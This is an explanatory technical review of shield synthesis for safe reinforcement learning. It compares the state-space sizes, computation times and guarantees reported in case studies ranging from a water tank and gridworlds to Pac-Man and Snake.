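# State-Space Sizes in Shield Synthesis Case Studies and Where Synthesis Breaks Down

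## What does shield synthesis compute, and which number is its state-space size?

Shield synthesis automatically constructs a safety component, called a shield, for a software agent that learns by trial and error. The shield permits only actions after which the agent can still stay safe, according to a model of its surroundings. The idea comes from work on reactive systems, which are programs that run continuously and respond to inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted it to learning agents. A computer constructs the shield by going through the model's states, so whether a shield can be built depends largely on the number of states. Published sizes range from a few hundred states to the 10^12 reported for the arcade game Pac-Man. They are hard to interpret mainly because they do not all measure the same thing.

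### The learner, the model and the rule

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, and receives a new state and a reward. Over many rounds it learns a policy, a way of choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a probability distribution over the next state for every state and action. The agent does not know these probabilities at the start, so it finds out that an action is harmful by trying it. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even an agent that has stopped exploring and only uses what it has learned is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions.

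Synthesis needs a model and a rule. The model is a finite abstraction that includes every safety-relevant behaviour of the real environment, and possibly others. It can be quite coarse, and it can be finite even when the environment has infinitely many states. Extra behaviours in the model restrict the agent more than necessary, because the shield guards against things that never happen. Missing behaviours are worse, because the shield offers no protection against a real danger that the model leaves out.

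The rule takes the form of a safety automaton, a finite machine that reads the run of the system and enters an error state when something breaks the rule. Its ordinary states serve as memory. The rule "The tank never runs dry" needs no memory because it only restricts what may hold at each moment. Alshiekh and colleagues note that one ordinary state and one error state suffice for every rule of this kind. "A valve that has just opened stays open for three seconds" needs more states because the machine has to track how long ago the valve moved.

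### From the product game to the permitted actions

Synthesis first pairs every state of the abstraction with every state of the safety automaton to form the product game, a two-player safety game on a finite graph. The agent picks actions, and the environment picks among the outcomes that the abstraction allows. The agent loses if play reaches an unsafe state. The game does not use probabilities, so an unlikely outcome counts as much as a likely one. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery drone beside a building. The drone can fly north or east, but the wind may push it into the wall either way, so its current position is already dangerous even though it has not crashed.

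The second step computes the winning region, the set of game states from which the agent can stay safe forever. Games of this type have a long past: Fijalkow, Aiswarya and colleagues (2023), in *Games on Graphs*, trace them to the study of automata and logic, from where they spread to program verification. *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021) sets out the standard method. Let V be the vertices of the game graph and E its edges, with each vertex belonging either to the agent or to the environment. For any set X of vertices, define

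Safe(X) = {agent vertices with at least one edge into X} ∪ {environment vertices with all their edges into X}.

These are the vertices from which the agent can make sure of being in X one move later. The computation starts with all vertices and shrinks the set:

X₀ = V,  Xᵢ₊₁ = Safe(Xᵢ).

Here, an unsafe state is an agent vertex without outgoing edges, so the first round removes it. The second round removes the vertices from which the environment can force play into an unsafe state in one move, the third removes those from which it can do so in two, and so on. The graph is finite and the sets only shrink, so they stop changing after at most |V| rounds. The remaining set W is the greatest fixed point of Safe, which is the largest set satisfying W = Safe(W). It is also the winning region, from which the agent can always keep play inside W, whatever the environment does.

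This procedure is slow if carried out literally, because each round checks every edge and there can be up to |V| rounds, for a total of up to |V| · |E| operations. Nearly all of that work is unnecessary, since a vertex's status can change only when one of its successors has just dropped out. A faster algorithm keeps a counter at each agent vertex for the number of edges that still lead into the surviving set. When a vertex drops out, the algorithm follows its incoming edges backwards. If an edge comes from an environment vertex, that vertex also drops out, because the environment can now leave the surviving set. If it comes from an agent vertex, the counter falls by one, and the vertex drops out when the counter reaches zero. Each vertex drops out at most once, so the algorithm follows each edge at most once and runs in O(|E|) time.

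*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) gives the time to build and solve the game as O(|S|), linear in the number of states. That agrees with the bound in edges as long as the number of actions and outcomes per state stays fixed, which it often does not. A model with n yes-or-no features has 2ⁿ states, so even with linear time, each added feature doubles the number of states and the time needed.

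The third step permits an action in game state g if every outcome that the abstraction allows for that action lies in W. Computer scientists call the resulting strategy maximally permissive because it contains every action that some winning strategy would use. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, taking that action brings a positive probability of breaking the rule, whatever the agent does afterwards. The shield can either give the agent the list of permitted actions before it chooses or replace the agent's choice if it is unsafe.

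Demanding safety against every possible outcome sometimes leaves no permitted action at all. A probabilistic shield blocks an action only when its computed risk is too high. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the current workflow of the synthesis tool Tempest, where the risk of action a in state s is

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a)(s′) · p(s′, h − 1).

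The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and P(s, a)(s′) is the probability of landing in s′. The horizon h is the number of future steps over which the tool checks safety, and p(s′, h − 1) is the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can achieve from s′ in the remaining steps. In their code example, the horizon is 15 steps and the threshold is 0.05. If every action in a state exceeds the threshold, the shield falls back on the least risky one. Könighofer and colleagues report that the computation takes time linear in the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. Two models with the same number of states can therefore differ tenfold in computation time if one has a horizon ten times as long.

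In offline shielding, Tempest computes the risk of every state-action pair once, before training, and stores the values. Online shielding computes the shield at runtime, only for states the agent is about to reach, so it may never analyze most of the state space.

### A water tank with 602 game states

Alshiekh and colleagues explain their method using a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the inlet valve is open. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must hold each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The learning agent operates the valve and tries to save energy. The heater's energy consumption depends on the water level, but the agent is not told how. The shield leaves out energy consumption because it does not need it to enforce the limits on the water level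 and valve.

The abstraction divides the water level into 100 one-litre steps, q0 to q99. With the valve open, the level stays in its step or rises by one or two steps. With the valve closed, it stays or falls by one step. The safety automaton has six ordinary states, qa to qf, arranged in a ring. In one of them, the valve is closed and may be opened. Opening it leads through two states where it must stay open, then to a state where it is open and may be closed. Closing it leads through two states where it must stay closed, then back to the first state.

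The paper gives 602 states for the product game. Six automaton states times 100 levels make 600, and the remaining two are merged states (own calculation from the published diagrams). One is the error state, which stands for all violations of the rule. The other, called the "paradise state", stands for everything that the abstraction rules out. If the real tank does something that the model excludes, such as gaining five litres in a second, the game counts as won for the agent, because a shield only has to work in environments that conform to its abstraction. The paper's description of the merging seems to contain an error. It puts the pairs with a *safe* automaton state into the error state, which would merge the other 600 states as well. The total is 602 only if "safe" should read "unsafe".

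This game is small enough to solve by hand, and the solution shows what the fixed point does (own calculation; step n covers levels from n to n + 1 litres). If the valve has just opened and must stay open for two more seconds, the level may rise by four steps in that time, so the agent loses if the level is in steps 95 to 98. If the valve must stay open for one more second, the agent loses in steps 97 and 98. If the valve must stay closed, the agent loses in steps 1 and 2 with two seconds left, and in step 1 with one second left. Besides these nine pairs, the twelve pairs in the outermost steps, q0 and q99, are also losing because the water may stay there for another second. So 21 of the 600 pairs fall outside the winning region, which fits Alshiekh and colleagues' remark that most states are winning and a few are not.

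Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow at up to 2 litres per second, and the level must not exceed 99 litres, so the shield must forbid opening it above 93 litres. Closing it commits the agent to three seconds of outflow at up to 1 litre per second, and the level must not fall below 1 litre, so closing is safe only at 4 litres or more (own calculation). Alshiekh and colleagues report the same two thresholds, which are not written in the specification but derived by the backward computation.

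The synthesis took less than a second in 2017, on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-4790K processor and 16 GB of memory.

### Five sizes for one problem

Even this tank has several sizes, depending on what one counts.

| Kind of size | What it counts | Water tank |
|---|---|---|
| Full state space | All configurations of the environment, including those that matter only for reward | Infinite, since the level is a real number |
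| Safety-relevant state space | Configurations left after dropping everything irrelevant to safety | Still infinite: level and recent valve movements |
| Cells | Boxes of the grid that divides a continuous state space | 100, one litre each |
| Product game | Pairs of abstraction state and automaton state | 602, after merging |
| Solved states | States that the algorithm built and analysed | 602, in a single computation |

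Two papers could report 100 and 602 states for the same shield, and other conventions make the counts differ even more. Alshiekh and colleagues combine both players' moves into one transition, whereas the textbook version of the game gives each player separate vertices. In the textbook version, the tank needs 600 vertices for the agent and 1,200 for the environment, one for each pair and action, not counting the merged states (own calculation). Some authors also delete unreachable states, an optional last step that Alshiekh and colleagues recommend.

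For grids, the number of states also depends on the granularity, the side length of a cell, which the authors choose. With half-litre cells, the tank would have 200 cells and 1,202 game states, but the physical problem would be no harder. The computation would grow faster than the number of cells or states, because a finer grid also splits the outcomes of each action into more cells. The number of edges would rise from roughly 2,400 to 7,200, three times as many for twice the states (own calculation, ignoring the rim of the tank).

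The largest difference in size is between the full state space and the problem the algorithm solved. In another experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, a simulated car drives around a block on a field of 480 × 480 pixels, which gives 230,400 positions, not counting the car's heading (own calculation). The shield's input records only which side of the car has a wall within 60 pixels, and synthesis took two seconds. The synthesis problem was far smaller than 230,400 states, but that is the number a reader could most easily take from the description.

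Dropping irrelevant features is routine. Könighofer and colleagues say a collision shield for a drone can ignore the outside temperature and the drone's destination, and Pranger and Könighofer include the same reduction in the first stage of their workflow because it makes synthesis tractable. This reduction can make headline figures ambiguous. When Könighofer and colleagues write in 2025 that current methods handle "environments with billions of states", it is unclear whether anyone stored billions of states or whether the figure describes the environment before irrelevant features were removed.

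The state count is also harder to state when synthesis is split into separate computations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) does the computation for each state independently and builds the final shield from separate shields for the individual adversaries. The solver therefore handles many small problems and never builds the product of their state spaces. For results of this kind, "solved states" has to mean the number of states in each computation, reported with the number of computations, because a single total would make them look like one enormous game.

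A meaningful comparison of two case studies requires the same kind of state-space size for each, and preferably the number of actions, the horizon and the hardware too. Few papers report all of these.

The water tank example already contains the three usual causes of breakdown in synthesis, which are the safety automaton, the abstraction and the game. The automaton for the three-second rule multiplied the size of the abstraction by six, and a valve with longer timers would multiply it by more. A grid that is too coarse may leave the agent no safe action, but a finer grid has more cells, and each additional continuous variable multiplies their number again. Solving the game takes time linear in the number of edges, but the computer has to hold the graph in memory while solving it, then keep a table of permitted actions or risks for as long as the agent runs.

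## How large are the shields computed for gridworlds and other small finite models?

Gridworlds, in which an agent moves from cell to cell on a board, are the most common test models for shields. They are finite from the start, so nobody has to choose a granularity. Published gridworlds and similar small models range from 15 states to a little over 100,000, and reported computation times are about two seconds or less. The largest model dates from 2025. Most of the 2026 models are far smaller, for reasons that have little to do with the limits of synthesis.

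### The two gridworlds of 2017

Besides the water tank, Alshiekh and colleagues tested a robot that moves north, south, east or west on two boards and earns a reward for visiting coloured regions in a fixed order. The 9 × 9 board has walls and four bombs, and the robot must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The 15 × 9 board has no bombs, but an opponent circles the centre, and the robot must not hit the opponent or a wall. Synthesis took 2 seconds for the 9 × 9 board and 0.6 seconds for the 15 × 9 board, on the same 16 GB desktop computer used for the water tank.

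Alshiekh and colleagues give no state counts, but they call both abstractions precise, so the counts here are our own estimates from the boards, ignoring walls. The 9 × 9 board has 81 positions. The bomb rule needs a memory with three values: off the bombs, first step on a bomb, and second step on a bomb. That makes at most 243 game states, plus the error state. Only about 85 of the 243 can occur if each bomb fills one cell.

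On the 15 × 9 board, the robot has 135 possible positions, and each state also includes the opponent's position. If the opponent follows a rectangular loop, the loop has at least 8 cells (a ring around a single cell) and at most 44 (the edge of the board), so the game has between 1,080 and 5,940 pairs of positions. If the opponent could go anywhere, there would be 18,225 pairs.

By this estimate, the game that took longer was at least four times smaller. The paper doesn't explain why it took longer. The bomb rule, which only the 9 × 9 board has, would triple its 81 positions to 243 states, far too few to make up the difference in size. The smaller board may also have had an opponent. The text applies the rule against hitting walls or the moving opponent to both experiments, but the picture caption mentions an opponent only on the larger board. With an opponent on a loop of up to 32 cells,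 the 9 × 9 game could have had as many as 7,776 states, making it the larger of the two.

Times this short seem at least as likely to come mostly from the program's fixed overhead and the way it encodes a problem. The shield for the simulated car also took two seconds, despite its very small input. The two gridworld times therefore can't be used to estimate how synthesis time grows with size.

### Limiting the risk instead of excluding it

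Most later work on small models uses probabilistic shields, since moves can go wrong at random. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set a limit p on the risk of the whole run and guarantee it both during and after training. Their method needs the lowest achievable probability β(s) of ever reaching an unsafe state from s. It is 1 if s is unsafe, and otherwise

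β(s) = minₐ Σ P(s, a)(s′) · β(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The usual way to solve this equation is value iteration, which starts with β = 0 for all safe states and applies the equation again and again. The values rise towards the true ones, so anyone who stops early has values that are too low, and a shield built from them would permit too much. Interval iteration adds a second sequence that approaches the true values from above, and the shield uses the upper values.

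The agent then carries a risk budget, which starts at p. With each action, it divides the budget among the possible next states. Each state must receive at least its β, and the average, weighted by probability, must not exceed the current budget. Suppose the budget is 0.05 and an action leads with probability 0.9 to a harmless state and with probability 0.1 to a state with β = 0.3. The action uses at least 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so the shield permits it, and the agent can enter the harmless state with a budget of about 0.022. With a budget of 0.02, the shield would block the action (own example).

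The agent learns in a model with infinitely many states, even on a 9 × 9 board, because the budget is a real number. Synthesis only required computing β for the 81 positions.

That board is the smallest of six test models. Two 20 × 20 boards with lava have 400 states each, a data buffer has 462, and a 15 × 15 board with bombs has 900. The largest model, a version of Pac-Man with one ghost on a 15 × 19 board, has more than 100,000 states after the researchers removed the coins. The paper doesn't report synthesis times or hardware. It notes that interval iteration was simple here because the models' end components, which are groups of states where an agent can remain forever, are all trivial. This structure made the models easier to solve than others of the same size might be.

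The figure of 900 is four times the number of cells on a 15 × 15 board. The factor of four may come from tracking which coloured region currently gives a reward, which would be irrelevant to safety (own inference).

### Models of 15 to 87,000 states

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the computation required, but its main result needs only five states. The start state leads to a left or right state with equal probability. In each, the agent can choose a harmless action or a fatal one, and the overall probability of disaster must not exceed 0.5. An agent that chooses the fatal action in only one of the two states stays within the limit, but an agent that chooses it in both is certain to fail. A shield that permits the fatal action in both states is therefore unsafe, while a shield that blocks it in either state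 interferes with an agent that was within the limit.

Heck and colleagues prove that, for every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, a shield cannot always be both safe and maximally permissive. A shield that allows no risk can be both. As a compromise, their online shield starts by permitting only the safest actions and records the actions the agent selects, even if it blocks them. After each episode, it permits more of the recorded actions as long as the worst-case risk stays within the limit.

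They tested this and other shields on four models:

- a corridor on a 5 × 3 board, with 15 states
- a power management problem, in which a device should serve many requests before its battery runs out, with 797 states
- a drone delivery task on a 13 × 8 board, with 1,859 states
- a drone delivery task on a 21 × 15 board, with about 87,000 states

The second drone board has three times as many cells as the first but 47 times as many states (own calculation), so a board's dimensions are a poor predictor of its model's size.

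All the shields in the comparison need the lowest achievable risk for every state, which took less than a second to compute for each of the four models on one core of an AMD EPYC 9124 processor with 16 GB of memory. At runtime, on the largest model, a shield that permits only the safest actions handled about 2,200 queries per second, including the simulation, and the online shield handled about 900.

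Memory use does not follow the number of states. With the online shield, the simulator needed an extra 432 MB on the drone model with 1,859 states, but only 99 MB on the one with 87,000. The record of past choices takes up the space, and it can grow with every query. The simpler shield keeps no such record and needed about 10 MB even on the largest model. No shield in the comparison added more than 500 MB.

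### Models with unknown probabilities

All the probabilistic shields so far require exact transition probabilities, which are rarely available in practice. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate them by trying every action in every state of a simulator, up to 20,000 times each. They compute an interval for each probability and build the shield for the worst values in the intervals. The risk limit then holds with 95% confidence.

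The state counts in their models depend heavily on which variables and which safety rule are included. A new version of the data buffer has 44,440 possible observations, but the fill level affects only the reward, so the shield's model omits it and has 2,222 states. A 15 × 15 board with bombs has 225 states when the rule is to avoid the bombs. Another rule lets the robot step on a bomb if it reaches a medic within ten steps and stays there for one more. This rule requires a 22-state automaton, and the product of the board and the automaton has 4,950 states.

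Another Pac-Man experiment uses a 7 × 10 board. Its abstraction keeps the positions and directions of Pac-Man and the ghost and has 4,624 states. It leaves out the coins, which can be in up to 2²⁸ configurations, so the full state space could have as many as 1.2 × 10¹² states (own calculation).

This Pac-Man model is less than a twentieth the size of the 2025 model. The researchers do not say why, but sampling is a plausible reason, because the amount of data needed grows with the number of states even when the computation is easy. With five actions and 20,000 samples for each state and action, the 2025 model would require ten billion simulated moves, while the newer one requires fewer than half a billion (own calculation).

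Too little data can also make synthesis fail. In one variant of the game, Pac-Man's moves go wrong 10% of the time. With few samples, the intervals were too wide for any shield to meet the required safety probability. The method produced a shield only with more samples, although the model had 4,624 states in both cases.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) computes shields for five models with between 202 and 2,000 states. The agent collects the data while it learns, without a simulator that can be set to any state. PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities in such models, recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes.

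This shield gives no strict guarantee, because in each state it accounts only for future risk, not for the risk the agent has already taken. In a model of two aircraft on a possible collision course, there was rarely an action below the shield's 5% risk threshold, so the shield mostly permitted the least risky actions available. The trained agent's probability of an unsafe episode was 8.3%.

The table groups the models by paper. "Not reported" means that the paper gives no figure for the synthesis itself.

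| Source | Year | Models and number of states | Kind of guarantee | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alshiekh and colleagues | 2017 | 9 × 9 board with bombs: not reported (own estimate: up to 243) | No violations | 2 s | Intel Core i7-4790K, 16 GB |
| Alshiekh and colleagues | 2017 | 15 × 9 board with opponent: not reported (own estimate: 1,080 to 5,940) | No violations | 0.6 s | Intel Core i7-4790K, 16 GB |
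| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | 2025 | Bombs: 81 and 900; lava: 400 and 400; data buffer: 462; Pac-Man: over 100,000 | Limit on total risk | Not reported | Not reported |
| Heck and colleagues | 2026 | Corridor: 15; power management: 797; drones: 1,859 and about 87,000 | Depends on the shield; limit on total risk for the online shield | Under 1 s for the safety values | One core of an AMD EPYC 9124, 16 GB |
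| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | 2026 | Data buffer: 1,040 and 2,222; bombs: 225 and 4,950; Pac-Man: 4,624 | Limit on total risk, with 95% confidence | Not reported | Intel Core i7-10700K, 32 GB, GeForce RTX 3080 |
| Brorholt and colleagues | 2026 | Two roads: 202; predator: 400; sinkholes: 400; aircraft: 1,665; gravity well: 2,000 | No strict guarantee | Not reported | Not reported |
| Pranger and Könighofer | 2026 | Slippery cliff and patrolling adversary: not reported | Risk threshold for each action | Not reported | Not reported |

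### Why the models are so small

None of these researchers enlarged a model until synthesis failed, so the table shows no upper limit. Synthesis for the larger drone model, which has 87,000 states, took under a second on one processor core. If the time grows in proportion to the number of states, a model ten times as large would take less than ten seconds (own extrapolation).

The experiments mostly measure how safe a shield is and how much freedom it leaves the agent. Heck and colleagues tested an agent that optimizes only for reward on the larger drone board, with a risk limit of 0.2. The shield permitting only the safest actions allowed 16% of the agent's choices, while the online shield allowed 73%, with a crash probability of 0.197. A board with millions of states would have added little to this comparison.

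Small models also make it possible to repeat an experiment many times. Brorholt and colleagues tested 21 configurations and ran each one 100 times. A run of 10,000 episodes, such as the one they show for the predator model, involves ten shield computations, so 100 runs of one configuration on one model require 1,000 (own calculation). Even one minute per shield would have been a serious burden at this scale.

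A model with a few hundred states can expose a serious flaw in a shield. In the model with 202 states, the agent chooses between two roads and follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives a higher reward but is dangerous. The trained agent's probability of an unsafe episode was 40.1% when the shield looked at most 75 steps ahead, and zero when it looked 100 steps ahead.

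Only Pranger and Könighofer describe size as an obstacle. Their tool Tempest stores every state individually, which they write restricts shielding to "small state spaces". They plan to add symbolic methods, which represent whole sets of states by formulas or diagrams. They do not define "small" or give state counts for their two demonstration boards. The restriction to small state spaces suggests that the "billions of states" mentioned in 2025 refer to environments before any reduction (own inference).

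## Were shields computed for whole arcade games such as Pac-Man?

No shield was computed for a whole arcade game such as Pac-Man. The 10^12 states reported for Pac-Man describe a model that nobody built. The researchers built the shield from many small computations, each covering one ghost for ten steps of play. The shields for Snake, Seaquest and other Atari games also cover only part of the game, either a few of its features or the next few moves. Shield synthesis always leaves things out, and much of what the Pac-Man study left out does not affect the result, but treating the ghosts one at a time can make a hopeless position look perfectly safe.

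### From 10^50 states to 10^6

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues trained an agent to play Pac-Man while a probabilistic shield kept it away from the ghosts (*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, 2020). The paper's 2018 preprint, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, gives the same Pac-Man figures. The agent gains 10 points for each dot it eats and 500 for clearing the maze. It loses one point per step and 500 if a ghost catches it.

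A state of the safety-relevant model records where Pac-Man is, where each of the m ghosts is, and whose turn it is to move. If the maze has |V| cells that are not walls, the number of states is

(m + 1) · |V|^(m + 1).

Jansen and colleagues give roughly 10^12 states for the classic maze, which is consistent with four ghosts and about 180 cells (own calculation). The full state space has about 10^50 states because it also includes which dots are left. Each dot doubles the number of states, so the factor of 10^38 between the two figures corresponds to about 126 dots (own calculation). Leaving out the dots does not reduce safety, since the ghosts in the model do not react to them.

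The ghosts move at random in this model. The researchers estimated the probabilities by watching ghosts in small mazes and counting how often a ghost took each direction, given roughly where Pac-Man was (near or far, north or south). These estimates are imprecise, and the errors add up over long predictions. Over an unlimited horizon, the probability of a violation was also often 1, so the researchers limited the horizon to ten steps. Unlike dropping the dots, this limit changes the problem, because the shield covers only captures within ten steps and a trap that closes on the eleventh counts as safe.

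A model with 10^12 states was still far too large to build, so the shield was computed for one state at a time. Each computation needs only the part of the maze that Pac-Man and the ghosts can reach in ten steps. Computing the states separately doesn't change the result, because the shield always permits the safest action, so the lowest achievable risk in one state does not depend on what the shield blocks in others.

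The researchers could also ignore ghosts too far away to reach Pac-Man within the ten-step horizon. If both move one cell per step, that applies to every ghost more than 20 cells away (own calculation). This simplification is also exact for that horizon.

Even so, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of ghosts. The last reduction was to compute the risk from each ghost separately and combine the results. With 180 cells, the formula gives 64,800 states for one ghost (own calculation). If the lowest achievable risks from two ghosts are r₁ and r₂, the combined risk is

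r = r₁ + r₂ − r₁ · r₂.

For example, risks of 10% and 20% combine to 28%. This follows from the inclusion-exclusion rule for independent events, which extends to any number of ghosts.

The shield then compares each action with the safest one available and permits it if δ · r is at most the lowest risk in that state, where r is the action's risk and δ is a number between 0 and 1. If the safest action has a risk of 2% and δ is 0.5, the shield permits actions with a risk of up to 4% (own example). With δ = 1 it permits only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it permits everything. The shield always permits at least one action. In the experiments, the researchers lowered δ whenever Pac-Man stopped making progress.

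### Four mazes and up to 269,426 checks

Jansen and colleagues ran the computations with Storm, a program that calculates probabilities in such models, on an Intel Core i7-4790K with 16 GB of memory. The times are for a single core. The win rate is the share of the 300 training games that ended successfully.

| Maze | Ghosts | Checks | Time | Average score without / with shield | Win rate without / with shield |
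|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 5,912 | 584 s | −359.6 / 535.3 | 0.04 / 0.84 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 5,841 | 1,072 s | −195.6 / 253.9 | 0.04 / 0.40 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 51,732 | 3,681 s | −220.8 / −40.5 | 0.01 / 0.07 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 269,426 | 19,941 s | −129.3 / 339.9 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

The largest shield took about five and a half hours to compute. Memory was not a problem, because the computer never held more than a small piece of the model at once.

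In the largest maze, the win rate was 0.00 with and without the shield, but the shield raised the average score from −129.3 to 339.9. For games that end in capture, the scoring rule implies that the agent ate an average of at least 93 dots per game with the shield, while the score without it can come from as few as 41 (own calculation). The agent was a very simple learner that judged a situation by the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision was imminent and whether a ghost was one step away. A better player might have won some of these games with the same shield.

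The researchers ran too few checks to have analyzed the joint positions of all four ghosts. With 180 cells, Pac-Man and four ghosts can be in about 1.9 × 10^11 joint positions, or 700,000 for every check (own calculation). *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) states explicitly that the offline computation covered one adversary and that the shield combined the results for several adversaries during play. Könighofer and Bloem worked on both this paper and the Pac-Man study.

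The size of each check is less clear. Jansen and colleagues write that they checked many models of roughly 10^6 states, but a check in the largest maze took 0.07 seconds on average. If all of those checks had been that large, a single core would have had to build and analyze over 13 million states per second (own calculation), which seems too fast. The figure of 10^6 probably describes the largest checks, or the models before the program removed unreachable states.

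By the formula, a model with one ghost would have at most 911,250 states, even if all 675 cells in the largest maze were open. One computation, working backwards from the last step to the first, could have covered them all instead of 269,426 separate checks (own inference). This holds only if a state records nothing beyond positions and turns, which the reported 10^6 makes doubtful. Still, it suggests that much of the time went into repeatedly starting small computations, so the five and a half hours are a poor measure of how hard the problem was.

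The same paper includes a warehouse in which forklifts carry packages from shelves to an exit. The learning agent controls one forklift and must not collide with the others. To save work, the researchers shielded only the agent's decisions at the crossings closest to the exit, where traffic is heaviest.

| Crossings shielded | Average score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −186 | 0.16 |
| 2 | −27.6 | 0.31 |
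| 4 | 303 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 420 | 0.71 |

Shielding more than eight crossings made little further difference. Jansen and colleagues give neither a state count nor a computation time for the warehouse, so it isn't evidence of how large a state space shield synthesis can handle. The example does show that shielding only a few places can prevent many accidents if someone knows in advance where the danger is.

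### Why separate ghosts make the risk look too low

Jansen and colleagues treat the ghosts separately because, they argue, a crash with one ghost is statistically independent of a crash with another. That is true if Pac-Man follows a fixed route, since each ghost moves independently. But the calculation uses the *lowest achievable* risk from each ghost, and each minimum may require a different route, while Pac-Man can take only one.

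Suppose Pac-Man stands in a long corridor with one ghost three cells to his left and another three cells to his right, and both always move towards him at his speed. With only the left ghost, he could run right and never be caught, so the lowest achievable risk is zero. The same is true with only the right ghost if he runs left. The combined risk is 0 + 0 − 0 · 0 = 0, but in the real game the ghosts catch him within three steps, whatever he does (own example).

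The shield assigns zero risk even to a first step towards one of the ghosts, because Pac-Man could still turn round in time if the other ghost did not exist. It therefore permits every move. Nothing can save him once he is in the corridor, so the rating matters a few moves earlier, when he stands at a junction and could still go elsewhere. The shield rates the corridor as free of risk and lets him enter.

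The error only ever goes in this direction (own derivation). Let v be the highest probability with which Pac-Man can avoid both ghosts for h steps, and let v₁ and v₂ be the corresponding probabilities for each ghost alone. The method uses v₁ · v₂ in place of v. With no steps left, the two are equal: both are 1 if no ghost has caught him and 0 otherwise. Now assume that v ≤ v₁ · v₂ holds everywhere with h − 1 steps left, and let Pac-Man make any move. If the ghosts move independently of each other, then

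E[v] ≤ E[v₁ · v₂] = E[v₁] · E[v₂],

where E is the average over the ghosts' next moves. Neither factor on the right can exceed what the best move against that ghost alone would achieve, so the inequality also holds with h steps left. The two sides can be equal only if some move is best against both ghosts at once. Otherwise, the calculated chance of survival is too high and the calculated risk too low.

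Jansen and colleagues report that, with three or four ghosts, a shield with a ten-step horizon could not keep Pac-Man from being encircled for long enough to finish the game. They attribute this to the horizon, which may well have contributed. But separate computations for each ghost also leave out the danger of encirclement, and a longer horizon would not fix that. In a long enough corridor, the calculated risk would still be zero after a hundred steps.

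The win rates don't show which cause mattered more. They fall from 0.84 with one ghost, where there is nothing to combine, to 0.40 with two and 0.07 with three, but the mazes also grew, so the agent had to survive longer to clear them. Computing the shield for two ghosts jointly and comparing it with the combined one would test this directly. Jansen and colleagues do not report such a comparison. In the 17 × 6 maze, the joint model would have at most 3.2 million states even without walls (own calculation), not much more than the size they report for their individual checks.

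The shield is still useful. It reliably detects danger from a single ghost, and scores improved in all four mazes. But the result for four ghosts is an approximation that underestimates the danger, and probabilistic shields already give weaker guarantees.

### The "billions of states"

Könighofer and colleagues cite the 2020 Pac-Man paper for their claim in *Communications of the ACM* that current methods handle "billions of states", but each computation in that paper had about a million states.

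No figure in the Pac-Man paper is in the billions. The closest is 10^12, a thousand billion. A claim of "billions" might be a mistranslation, since 10^12 is "eine Billion" in German and several of the authors work in Austria or Germany, but this is a guess. Multiplying the 269,426 checks by 10^6 states each gives about 270 billion, but that would count the same few cells of the maze repeatedly.

The sentence is defensible if "handle" means that a shielded agent acted in an environment of that size, but wrong if it means that synthesis solved that many states. Anyone planning a shield for a new problem with a billion safety-relevant states can't conclude from the Pac-Man study that current tools will be able to compute it. They would first have to find out whether their problem also splits into small parts, and whether those parts interact as the ghosts do. The article is also cautious on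 this point and adds that real applications may need methods that scale much further.

### Snake: computing only what comes next

*Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf et al., 2020) applied online shielding to a two-player version of Snake. Each player steers a snake through corridors, tries to eat all the apples of its own colour and loses if its snake runs into a snake's body. The snake can change direction only at crossings. While it moves along a corridor, the shield calculates the risk of each direction at the next crossing, accounting for everything the other snake might do in the meantime. If the opponent decides before the snake arrives, the shield can update its results.

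A state records the head and tail of each snake and the crossings its body covers. The program builds only the states the snakes can reach within the horizon, rather than the complete safety-relevant model. The researchers do not say how many states the complete model would have.

What they do report is how computation time grows with the horizon, measured over 200 computations for each setting:

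| Horizon | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 17 steps | Under 1 s | Under 1 s |
| 20 steps | Under 1 s | About 3 s |
| Close to 30 steps | Over 10 s | In the range of minutes |

The time grows exponentially with the horizon. Snake length made little difference, although a longer snake can be arranged in the maze in many more ways.

In the extended 2022 version, Könighofer and colleagues derive an upper bound on the number of reachable states. Let h be the horizon, l the length of the snakes, and nₐ and nₑ the number of decision points that the agent's snake and the enemy snake can reach within h steps. The agent's snake can bend at up to nₐ points, which gives it at most h · l^nₐ states. With the enemy snake included, the bound becomes

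O(h · l^nₐ · l^nₑ).

Each additional opponent would multiply this by another power of l. With 15 steps and three decision points per snake, the expression gives 15 million states for snakes of length 10 and 171 million for snakes of length 15, more than eleven times as many (own calculation). The measured times increase far less, so the bound must be very loose. It explains why a long horizon takes so much computation, since it includes more decision points, but gives little indication of how many states the program analyzed.

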